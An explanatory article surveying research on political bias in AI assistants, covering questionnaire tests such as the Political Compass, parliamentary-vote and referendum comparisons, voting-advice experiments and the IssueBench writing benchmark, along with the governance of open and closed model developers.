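# Political Bias in AI Assistants: Do Closed Commercial Models Lean, and Would Open Ones Differ?

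## What counts as political bias, and what do "open", "closed" and "for-profit" mean?

Political bias in AI assistants is a tendency of programs such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to favour one side on contested political questions. These programs run on large language models (LLMs), statistical systems that produce text one fragment at a time. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, researchers have tested these models with political questionnaires, essay tasks and pairs of matched requests. Most such tests have placed most assistants left of centre, though the size of the lean, and occasionally its direction, varies with the model and the test. Ownership is one suspected cause. A few companies build the best-known assistants, keep the models private and sell access, so a model from a university, or one that anybody can download, might answer differently. Checking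 this requires defining the terms first, because "bias", "open" and "commercial" each have several meanings.

### How developers build an assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and has the model predict each next fragment. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which can continue a socialist pamphlet or a libertarian one but does not reliably answer questions. Whose writing it imitates most readily depends on the mix of text used in training.

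Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example answers, then has people or other models compare pairs of answers and adjusts the weights toward the kind they prefer. When people do the comparing, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A political lean can enter through the writers of the examples, the raters, or the guidelines the raters follow, even if nobody intends it. For this reason, *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends recruiting raters from a wider range of political backgrounds.

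Two more layers sit outside the weights. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. An instruction not to share opinions on abortion, for example, will change the answers, and the company can add or delete it without retraining the model. The second is the rest of the finished product, which may include a search engine that supplies web pages to the model and filters that block certain requests or replies. These layers do not always determine the political lean of the answers. Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, and found that it cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning, but its answers to a standard political questionnaire were still left of centre.

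These layers complicate comparisons between models. A tester who types questions into the ChatGPT app measures all of them at once, while a researcher who downloads a model and runs it on a university's computers measures the weights and little else. Some of the difference between two assistants may therefore come from the layers around the weights. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on Swedish writing tasks in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, and they caution against reading patterns in the models' output as direct evidence of an underlying ideology. Training data, post-training, system instructions and safety policies could each produce such patterns.

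### Three kinds of bias

*Position slant* means consistently taking one political side's positions. *Unequal treatment* means giving one side's requests more help, better arguments or fewer caveats than the other's. *Perceived slant* is the political lean that human readers see in an answer. A model can show one of these kinds of bias and not another.

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant whether the country should admit more migrants. The assistant gives the main arguments for and against at equal length and declines to choose, so it shows no position slant. A tester then sends the same assistant paired prompts, which are requests that differ only in their politics. One asks for a speech for higher immigration and the other for a speech for lower immigration. The assistant writes 600 vivid words in favour but only 350 against, and opens the second speech with a warning about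 stereotypes, which is unequal treatment. Finally, a panel of readers reviews the original, balanced answer, which uses the word "undocumented" for some migrants. The conservatives on the panel rate it as left-leaning, while the liberals notice no lean.

The reverse can also happen. A model might favour lower taxes whenever a user presses it for a view, but still write equally good speeches for both parties. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a model may refuse to write a persuasive social-media post but agree to write a policy memo on the same issue, so a test that uses only one kind of request can miss what another would detect.

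Slanted answers can influence readers, who don't reliably notice the slant. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and had each talk to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, and a neutral version served as the control. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise the split after the conversation. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version took 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 to education. Only 54% of the people who talked to a slanted version recognised it as biased.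 Those who recognised the bias shifted about as much as those who did not, although the sample was too small to rule out that recognising it offered some protection.

In the other task, on obscure topics such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), opinions also tended to move toward the model's side. But on topics that liberals usually support, the liberal version moved people no further than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved both Democrats and Republicans leftward. So a model that its makers consider neutral can still shift opinion. The experiment is a reason to care about slant, but it can't be used to estimate how today's assistants affect voters, because the researchers told their models to be partisan, used one model that is now old, and measured opinions straight after the chat.

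### Biased compared with what?

An answer can only be slanted relative to some reference point, and researchers pick different ones. Some use the median voter and call a model unbiased if its positions match the middle of public opinion. Others check whether a model gives each party's case the same space and care. Still others count an answer as biased when it departs from what expert evidence supports.

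These baselines conflict. Suppose that 60% of a country's voters want rent control, its two main parties disagree about it, and most economists who study housing think it reduces the supply of flats. An assistant that reports only the economists' view follows the evidence, but it leans right of the median voter and fails the standard of equal space by leaving out one party's case. If the developer rewrites the answer to please the voters, the answer no longer reflects the research.

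Expert evidence alone cannot settle the matter, because it covers only part of most disputes. Economists can estimate how rent control affects construction, but not how much weight a current tenant's security should have against a future tenant's choice. Giving equal space to a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one also misleads readers about both, a fault critics call "both-sidesism".

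Baselines also differ between countries, so a claim that a model "leans left" is incomplete without the country and the baseline used. A position on health care that counts as moderate in Stockholm may count as left-wing in Texas. Bruinsma and colleagues compared their six models with all eight parties in the Swedish parliament. With that many parties, even "equal space" is ambiguous, because it could mean an eighth of the answer for each party or a share in proportion to its votes. Governments have also begun to set their own baselines. A US executive order, for example, calls for "ideological neutrality" in the models that federal agencies buy.

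### Why full neutrality is out of reach, and what developers can do instead

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no choice of baseline removes the problem. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why nobody can fully achieve it. The idea of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral either, because moderation is a political position. Silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. An outsider also couldn't verify neutrality, because that would require knowing the developer's intentions or foreseeing every consequence. Another obstacle is technical, since people write and select the training data. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so a model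 that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

These arguments don't all apply equally well to chatbots. Staying silent while a strong country attacks a weak one plainly helps the strong one, but it is less clear whom a chatbot helps by declining to endorse a candidate. Fisher and colleagues also concede that narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values like tolerance. Their practical conclusion still holds, though. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so a developer can get closer to it without fully achieving it. They describe eight ways to try, each with a drawback.

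| Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users go without information they may need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Frustrating, and the choice of facts can itself hint at a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Long answers, both-sidesism, and disputes over what is "reasonable" |
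| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The slanted content can still sway the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same treatment | No tailoring to the person |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that mirrors their own politics | Reinforces what people already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Reveals the bias without removing it |
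| Neutrality through diversity | Many differently slanted models compete | Confusion, and room for unsafe models |

Two of these techniques, uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality, contradict each other. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the model M should give about the same answer to a question x whether the user details it has are K (say, an address in a conservative state) or L (an address in a liberal one). Under reflective neutrality, the model should give those two users different answers. A promise of "neutrality" is therefore ambiguous unless the company says which kind it means.

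Neutrality through diversity is the technique that ownership affects most directly. It requires only that answers to a question vary enough across all the models in use, and places no demand on any single model. A country's newspapers can similarly be balanced as a group while each has its own political line. Fisher and colleagues judged in 2025 that models were not yet this diverse, because most shared a liberal lean.

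They also checked which techniques four models of the time used in practice: the closed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time. Llama took a side without flagging it in 8.1% of its answers, and R1 did so in 20.8%. The researchers suggest that the filters around closed products may account for some of the gap. These figures are tentative because the researchers chose which technique was right for each kind of question, and GPT-4o, the model that came out best, labelled the answers. Human checkers looked at 15 answers per set of questions and reached 75% agreement.

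The baseline problem recurs in the same test's results on statements drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers wanted a plain answer to these, but Claude gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. Whether that is good balance or misplaced hedging depends on whether one thinks those rights are still open to debate.

### Open, closed, commercial and non-commercial

Arguments about ownership often conflate four questions: whether anyone can download the weights, whether anyone can inspect the training data, whether the developer seeks profit, and who controls the developer. People can use a closed model only through its developer's product or paid interface. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, though its training data may stay secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. The following grid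 groups models by whether their weights are public or secret and by type of developer.

| | Commercial developer | Non-commercial developer |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google), Grok (SpaceX) | Almost none |
| Public weights | DeepSeek (the company of that name), Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google), gpt-oss (OpenAI) | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Pythia (EleutherAI), Apertus (Swiss public institutions) |

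The table classifies models rather than companies because some companies, including OpenAI and Google, have both closed and open-weight models. Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed, and Grok's maker has released the weights of some older versions. OLMo, Pythia and Apertus are fully open. Pythia, from 2023, is a family of base models made for research, so it has no assistant behavior to test.

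Models with "public weights" also come with different legal permissions, which can change from one release to the next. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. Qwen3 and gpt-oss, both from 2025, use the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as do OLMo, Pythia and Apertus. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 3.3, which forbids certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Google also set its own terms for Gemma 3, including a list of banned uses.

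The companies in the "commercial" column also differ in legal form. Google belongs to Alphabet, a conventional listed corporation. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company that can distribute its profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form lets directors pursue shareholders' financial interests together with a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects.

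OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*), a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, initially held 26% of the company's shares but appoints the company's entire board and can replace directors at any time. When the structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so these directors were largely overseeing themselves. The campaign group Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It nonetheless found that the documents require the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders in safety and security decisions, and give the Foundation real power to halt a model's release. The political tone of an answer probably would not count as a safety decision. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 to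 list on the stock market.

Anthropic has already gone public, raising a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the shares they vote, is supposed to hold the company to its mission. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trust elects three of the board's seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust helps nominate the seventh, who also needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. A law professor whom Ortutay interviewed doubts that the trust could remove a majority of the directors if it disagreed with the company.

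Grok's maker has the most concentrated leadership of the four. Elon Musk was chief executive of both SpaceX and the AI company xAI when he combined them in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX went public in June. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026).

No well-known assistant comes from a nonprofit or public body that keeps its weights secret. OpenAI, a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, comes closest. This gap limits what any comparison can prove. Claude and OLMo, for example, differ in profit motive, secrecy of weights and data, model size and post-training budget. Comparing GPT with gpt-oss, or Gemini with Gemma, at least holds the developer constant.

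## What do political questionnaires show, and how far can they be trusted?

The most direct way to test a model for position slant is to give it a political questionnaire written for people. Much of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from such tests. Nearly all of them are forced-choice tests, in which the model must pick from fixed answers and a formula converts its choices into a political position.

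### How the Political Compass turns answers into coordinates

The best-known example is the Political Compass, a website online since 2001. It has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. It gives two scores between −10 and +10, an economic score that runs from left to right and a social score that runs from libertarian to authoritarian. A "libertarian-left" result means both scores are negative.

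The site keeps its formula private, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 randomly completed questionnaires, recorded the resulting coordinates, and fitted weights to most of them. On the 50 questionnaires they held back for testing, their version was off by about 0.003 of a point. The reconstructed formula is a simple sum in which each answer adds or subtracts a fixed amount on one axis. Eighteen propositions count toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social axis. The remaining one, about whether a free market needs limits on monopolies, affects neither.

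The two extreme answers to an economic item are 1.11 points apart on average, compared with 0.47 points for a social item. This difference makes up for the smaller number of economic items, since 18 economic items × 1.11 and 43 social items × 0.47 both come to about 20 points, the full width of the scale.

Take the proposition that economic globalisation should serve people in general rather than corporations, where agreement counts as left. Suppose that it has the average weight and that its four answers are evenly spaced. "Strongly disagree" is then worth +0.555, "disagree" +0.185, "agree" −0.185 and "strongly agree" −0.555. A model that picks "strongly agree" moves about half a point to the left. Debevc and colleagues use a finer method, reading off the probability that the model assigns to each answer. If those probabilities are 60% for "strongly agree", 30% for "agree" and 10% for "disagree",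 the item contributes

0.6 × (−0.555) + 0.3 × (−0.185) + 0.1 × (+0.185) = −0.37.

Adding the contributions of the other 17 economic items gives the economic coordinate.

The Compass has so few economic items that one answer can shift a model's economic score considerably. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave the test to 26 models, and Grok 4 averaged −0.44 on the economic axis. Switching its answer on one average item from the left-most option to the right-most would have moved Grok 4 to the right side of the axis.

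The scoring can also make some meaningless answering habits look like political positions. A model that chose "strongly disagree" every time would score zero on the economic axis, because agreement counts as left on nine items and as right on the other nine. On the social axis the split is 12 to 31, so the same model would land 4.36 points from the centre. Random guessing averages out to the exact centre, so a central score can come from moderate views or from a model too weak to follow the questions. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, scored near the centre, and its answers leaned left about as often as random guesses would.

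The centre of the questionnaire's scale, (0, 0), is not a meaningful benchmark, because it is not calibrated to the average voter of any country and the propositions have hardly changed since 2001.

### The first tests all pointed left

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Hartmann and colleagues reported that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Part of their evidence came from voting advice applications, the online quizzes that match European voters to parties.

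Motoki and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of the arbitrary centre by having ChatGPT answer a questionnaire normally, then again while impersonating a supporter of one side, and comparing the answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's correlations with the normal answers as 0.957 for the impersonated Democrat and −0.118 for the impersonated conservative. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.) ChatGPT's answers also resembled those of Labour supporters in Britain and Lula supporters in Brazil. The method's weakness is that ChatGPT also produces the partisan answers used for comparison. If its impression of a Republican is a caricature, its normal answers will look further from Republican views than they are.

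Both studies looked at ChatGPT. In Rozado's 2024 study, 24 conversational models also came out left of centre on standard political orientation tests. That made the result hard to attribute to one company's product, but it still depended on the assumption that a model's answers to a quiz reveal something stable.

### What happens when the wording changes

Röttger and colleagues (2024) challenged that assumption. They found that models' answers changed when they reworded the prompt, and changed again when they stopped forcing a choice. People rarely talk to a chatbot by offering it four options and forbidding it to explain, so the forced answer may not match what users see. The later IssueBench test uses realistic writing requests instead. The forcing can be strict; Sakhawat and colleagues, for example, instructed their models to output only a code for one of the permitted answers.

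Some models refuse to answer even then, and can be left out of the results. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave the Swiss voting quiz Smartvote to 72 models and dropped four that refused more than a quarter of the questions. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 84%. A user who asks that model the same questions is likely to get no position, which a chart of scores doesn't show.

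Debevc and colleagues measured how much the details of the test matter. They used eight open-weight models, four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and varied eight features of the prompt:

- the language, out of 14;
- the introductory text, if any;
- the wording of the instruction;
- whether the question or the options came first;
- whether letters or numbers labelled the options;
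- the order of the options and labels;
- the length of the description, when they told a model to play a political role;
- the wording of that description.

These features allow 134,400 combinations, so the researchers drew a spread-out sample of 300 for each model and role and tested the model on all 62 propositions with each combination.

Phrasing, language and answer format all affected the models' scores. Changing the language often shifted a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One introductory text, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a larger effect. When the models wrote out their answers in English, this text moved their social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points toward the authoritarian end, apparently because it made them more willing to agree with any statement, including one about racial superiority.

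Even so, most models averaged out as libertarian-left. In the larger models, the lean also appeared in individual answers. Without an assigned role, Gemma 3 27B's answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction on 71% of economic items and 70% of social ones, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers told it to answer as a centrist, its answers mostly just became milder. The share of "strongly" answers on economic items fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of answers to those items still pointed left.

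Debevc and colleagues also ran a version in which the model first wrote a free answer and then chose the option that matched it. The scores moved further from the centre, whereas they should have moved closer if the forced choice had created the lean. In ordinary chat, they were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than under direct multiple choice, although these differences could be due to chance. When Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, the gaps were 1.91 and 1.54 points. These estimates are rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two formats, and the model still had to pick an option at the end. The experiment suggests that letting a model answer freely first can change its score without making it more neutral.

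Other researchers have also found that models lean in a consistent direction, though the details vary. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) tested eight models with the Compass propositions, using their own scale from −1 to +1. All eight scored as economically left and socially libertarian. When GPT-4.1 mini was given the propositions in Czech instead of English, its economic score moved 0.49 to the right from −0.825, more than halfway to the centre but still on the left.

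A model's stance on a single issue is less stable than its average across many issues. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 disputes, most of them international, such as the status of Kashmir and China's policies in Tibet. They asked directly, added an argument for the opposing side, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question, and asked in local languages. The stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 pairs of model and issue, or 55%. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. Some of these prompts were meant to change the model's answer, which made the test harder than paraphrasing the questions, but the results still show that a single reply is weak evidence of a model's stance.

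### What the axes measure

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing, so Sakhawat and colleagues gave their 26 models three questionnaires, ten times each. The scores were steady across repetitions, and on most scales differences between models accounted for roughly 90% or more of the variation. The researchers kept the prompts fixed, however, so the scores might still change if the prompts were reworded. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models had average scores that were libertarian-left. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was economically left and very slightly authoritarian.

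A comparison with another quiz, SapplyValues, raised doubts about what the Compass's social score measures. SapplyValues splits the social axis into two scales, one for authority against liberty and one for cultural progressivism against conservatism. The Compass labels the ends of its social axis "authoritarian" and "libertarian", so its social score should correlate strongly with the authority scale. The correlation was only 0.05. With the progressive scale, on which closed models scored higher than open-weight ones, it was −0.64. The two quizzes' economic scales agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.55.

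The table gives average scores for individual models. Both quizzes use scales from −10 to +10, where negative numbers mean left or libertarian.

| Model | Economic, Compass | Economic, SapplyValues | Social, Compass | Authority, SapplyValues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −3.7 | −7.8 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −5.0 | −1.5 | −5.4 | +2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −1.7 | −5.5 | +1.4 |
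| Grok 4 | −0.4 | +1.5 | −5.8 | −4.4 |
| Command R | −1.4 | −2.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.1 is firmly libertarian on one quiz and mildly authoritarian on the other. Grok 4 is slightly left on one economic scale and slightly right on the other. When a study based on the Compass calls chatbots "libertarian", it is safer to read this as "culturally progressive" and to draw no conclusion about how much power the models would give the state. The models sit close together on the Compass, which tends to weaken any correlation. This could partly explain the correlation of only 0.05, but the same models still produced the correlation of −0.64.

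Sakhawat and colleagues then tested whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour in a practical task. They gave each model the headline and opening paragraph of about 1,000 news articles and had it rate their political slant on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. They measured errors against the ratings of Ground News, a site that combines the judgments of several media monitors. On average, the models placed articles 0.26 of a step too far left. But a model's economic score on the questionnaire barely predicted its errors on economic news, explaining 0.4% of the variation. The researchers ran this check only for economic scores, so a link with cultural scores remains possible.

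On the same task, the models correctly labelled 19.2% of far-left items but only 2.1% of far-right ones. This gap deserves less confidence because the far-left figure comes from 78 ratings, with 26 models each rating the same three articles. Ground News also rates whole outlets rather than articles, so a model that labels a mild story from a far-right outlet "centre" may be correct.

### Tests built on real parties and votes

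One response to these problems is to replace the general quiz with motions from real parliaments. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected motions that parliaments had voted on: 2,701 from the Netherlands (2022–2024), 10,584 from Norway (2018–2024) and 2,480 from Spain (2016–2025). They removed the persuasive preambles, leaving only the proposed action, and told each model to vote for or against it. In the Spanish test, models could also abstain. They then compared the models' votes with those of 15 Dutch, nine Norwegian and ten Spanish parties.

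This design avoids two faults of the quizzes. The researchers took the motions from a whole period instead of handpicking questions, and they compared the models with real parties instead of an arbitrary centre. In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing parties, such as the PVV in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway and Vox in Spain. Rewording the prompt in the Dutch and Norwegian tests flipped some of the smaller models' votes but did not change the overall pattern.

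The researchers also converted the votes into positions on two 0-to-10 scales, one economic and one cultural, that political scientists use to rate European parties. In the Netherlands, the models' economic positions, at about 4 to 6, were close to those of the progressive parties. On the cultural scale, where those parties score 1 or 2, the models scored 5 or 6, near the Christian democrats. The models were therefore less progressive on culture than the parties they most often voted with, which differs from the Compass result.

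In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues kept each motion the same but told the model which party had proposed it. Most models supported motions less when a right-wing party was named, and this effect was especially strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. This suggests that the models react to party names in addition to any views they have about policy. The models were small or old even when the study appeared, and the only ones from OpenAI were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the results do not describe today's leading assistants.

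In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues in Denmark tested newer models on questionnaires that candidates for parliament had answered, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). Models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families took positions on statements from the 2022 and 2026 candidate tests, and the researchers mapped these positions on an economic and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. All the models landed at the centre or to the left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

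The most reliable finding from political questionnaires is the direction in which models lean. Researchers have found the same direction with general quizzes, candidate tests and parliamentary motions, in several countries and under hundreds of wordings. These tests have different faults, so no single bad question or scoring formula can explain the agreement. Exact positions are unreliable because a score of −5.0, for example, applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, language and quiz, and changing any of them can move it by a point or more. Ranking two models half a point apart is therefore pointless unless the researchers have varied the wording and averaged the results.

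### Concrete decisions and voting advice

The direction of the lean becomes less certain when models face specific decisions. Barmettler compared two kinds of test in Switzerland. The first was the Smartvote questionnaire, whose questions include whether the country should have a national minimum wage. The 66 models that gave enough usable answers formed a tight centre-left cluster when compared with 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The second test used 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, read a short official summary of each proposal and voted yes or no.

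For each model, Barmettler calculated the correlation between parties' left-right positions and the model's agreement with them. On Smartvote the average was −0.77, meaning that models tended to agree less with parties further to the right. On the referendums it was +0.34, and most models agreed most with The Centre or the centre-right FDP. Smartvote has four answer options and a referendum only two, which affects the size of the agreement figures, but Barmettler argues that it can't reverse their order. A model's position on Smartvote also didn't predict which side it favoured in the referendums.

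Barmettler's most plausible explanation is that the models are cautious about change. Left-wing parties recommended a yes more often than others did, so a model that rejects many proposals agrees with them less often, whatever its politics. Grok 4.20 is the extreme case, voting yes on only three of the 48 proposals and rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. Mistral's model voted yes on eight. But the other six models split their votes almost evenly, so a general tendency to vote no can't explain the whole shift. This also suggests a weakness in the parliamentary tests, since a model that tends to answer "for" will match whichever parties support the most motions.

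Eight models and one country are a small basis for a general rule. Some models may also have remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4, for example, matched the national outcome in 97.9% of them. Remembering who won would not by itself make a model favor one party, but it could pull its votes toward the majority. Even so, the finding shows that a left-leaning quiz score is poor evidence of how a model would vote on a specific bill. The Swedish writing tests by Bruinsma and colleagues also put five of six models, all except Grok, near the political middle, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

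Voting advice also differs from the quiz results. Brandl's team in Denmark built fictitious voters from the answers of real candidates and had chatbots recommend a party to each one. The chatbots recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never gave Venstre, the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. Those three are on the right, but so is Liberal Alliance, so the pattern is more complicated than a preference for the left.

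In Germany, the advice leaned right instead. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents and asked it to suggest a party for each. Gemini suggested the right-wing populist AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matches voters to the party closest to them on the issues they care about most. It almost never suggested Die Linke or the BSW, both economically left-wing. A recommendation depends on how a model represents the parties as well as on any political lean of its own, so a model could score left on the Compass and still recommend the AfD too often.

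## Which side do the assistants take in ordinary answers and writing?

People ask chatbots for essays, speeches, explanations of disputes and, before elections, advice on how to vote, and the answers may take a side that nobody requested. These answers are much closer to what users see than responses to a 62-item questionnaire, which few people give a chatbot. But they are harder to score, because someone has to read each one and decide which way it leans.

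### Writing requests from real conversations

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, a test based on requests that people had sent to chatbots. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations and narrowed them down to about 32,000 English messages on political matters. From these they extracted 212 issues, such as capitalism, cryptocurrency regulation and the Yugoslav Wars. They also made 3,916 templates by removing the topic from real writing requests. Annotators deleted any wording that favoured a side but kept the users' spelling mistakes.

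Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining 212 issues, 3,916 templates and 3 wordings gives 2,490,576 prompts. To keep the computing manageable, the researchers used only 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt, which produced 5,000 texts per model on every neutrally worded issue.

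A model grader then put each text into one of six categories:

- 1, only pro: the text gives only the case for the issue;
- 2, mostly pro: it favours the issue but briefly mentions the other side;
- 3, neutral or ambivalent;
- 4, mostly con: it opposes the issue but briefly mentions the other side;
- 5, only con: it gives only the case against;
- refusal.

The grader was Llama 3.1 70B, also one of the eight models tested. Two of the researchers labelled 500 texts by hand to check it. Measured against their labels, its F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) was 0.77, or 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same answer. It almost never mislabelled a text supporting an issue as opposing it, or the reverse.

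Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a majority stance on an issue if at least half of its texts fall into a single category. The table shows how many of the 212 neutrally worded issues met that standard.

| Model | Pro (1 or 2) | Neutral (3) | Con (4 or 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 55 | 43 | 156* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 160 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58 | 68 | 33 | 159 |
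| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60 | 71 | 31 | 162 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 171 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66 | 65 | 39 | 170 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 171 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 180 |

*Includes one issue on which the model mostly refused.

The totals count consistent neutrality as a stance. GPT-4o mini had a majority stance on 180 issues but took a side on only 111 of them. Taking a side is harmless in some of those cases, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which hardly anyone wants a balanced essay. Even if GPT-4o mini took a side on all 25, it leaned one way on 86 others without being told to.

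GPT-4o mini was reliably neutral on the ethics of abortion and of genetic engineering, but it wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and about reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans. The wording of the issues may explain part of this difference. "The ethics of abortion" is a topic for debate and lends itself to a two-sided essay, while "the reduction of carbon emissions" is a goal. A template about "the costs of climate policy" might have produced different texts.

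Users who ask for a particular side usually get it. With the positive wording, GPT-4o mini consistently wrote in favour on 167 issues, and with the negative wording it consistently wrote against on 197. But it often included points for the other side, and it complied less readily when a request went against its default. The more one-sidedly it praised something unprompted, the less often it wrote a purely critical text on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues).

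### Similar models, closer to Democrats than to Republicans

The eight models came from four developers. Llama and Qwen are open-weight models from companies, OLMo 2 is a fully open model from a nonprofit, and GPT-4o mini is closed. The stances in their texts were still very similar.

Röttger and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how two models spread their texts across the six categories. It runs from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for spreads that don't overlap. Averaged over all issues, the largest divergence between any two models was 0.02. Two models would differ by about that much on a single issue if one wrote 50% of its texts in favour and 50% against, and the other wrote 66% in favour and 34% against. So the models clearly shared a profile, though they were not interchangeable on every issue.

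The models differed most on two issues, both about Chinese politics. Qwen 2.5 72B often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China and mostly favourably about China's political system. The other developers' models leaned negative on the restrictions and were more critical of the political system.

To tell whether a stance on an issue is a partisan lean, it has to be compared with what parties or their voters want. Röttger and colleagues could do this for 20 of the issues using iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer yes-or-no policy questions. They scored both voter groups and models by subtracting the share against a policy from the share in favour. For models, these are shares of the texts they wrote, so a model with 70% of its texts for a policy and 20% against scores +0.5.

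On 17 of the 20 issues, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On same-sex marriage, the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, near the Democrats' almost unanimous support, whereas Republicans scored −0.24. On the death penalty, the models scored about −0.5, to the left of both parties' voters, with Democrats almost evenly split at −0.04.

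A voter score reflects disagreement among many people, while a model's score reflects how consistently one model's essays take the same side. A model that mildly favours a policy in every essay scores +1, the same as an electorate that supports the policy unanimously. This tends to make models look more extreme than voters. It may help explain why they went beyond both parties on 10 of the 20 issues, but it can't explain why they usually went in the Democrats' direction.

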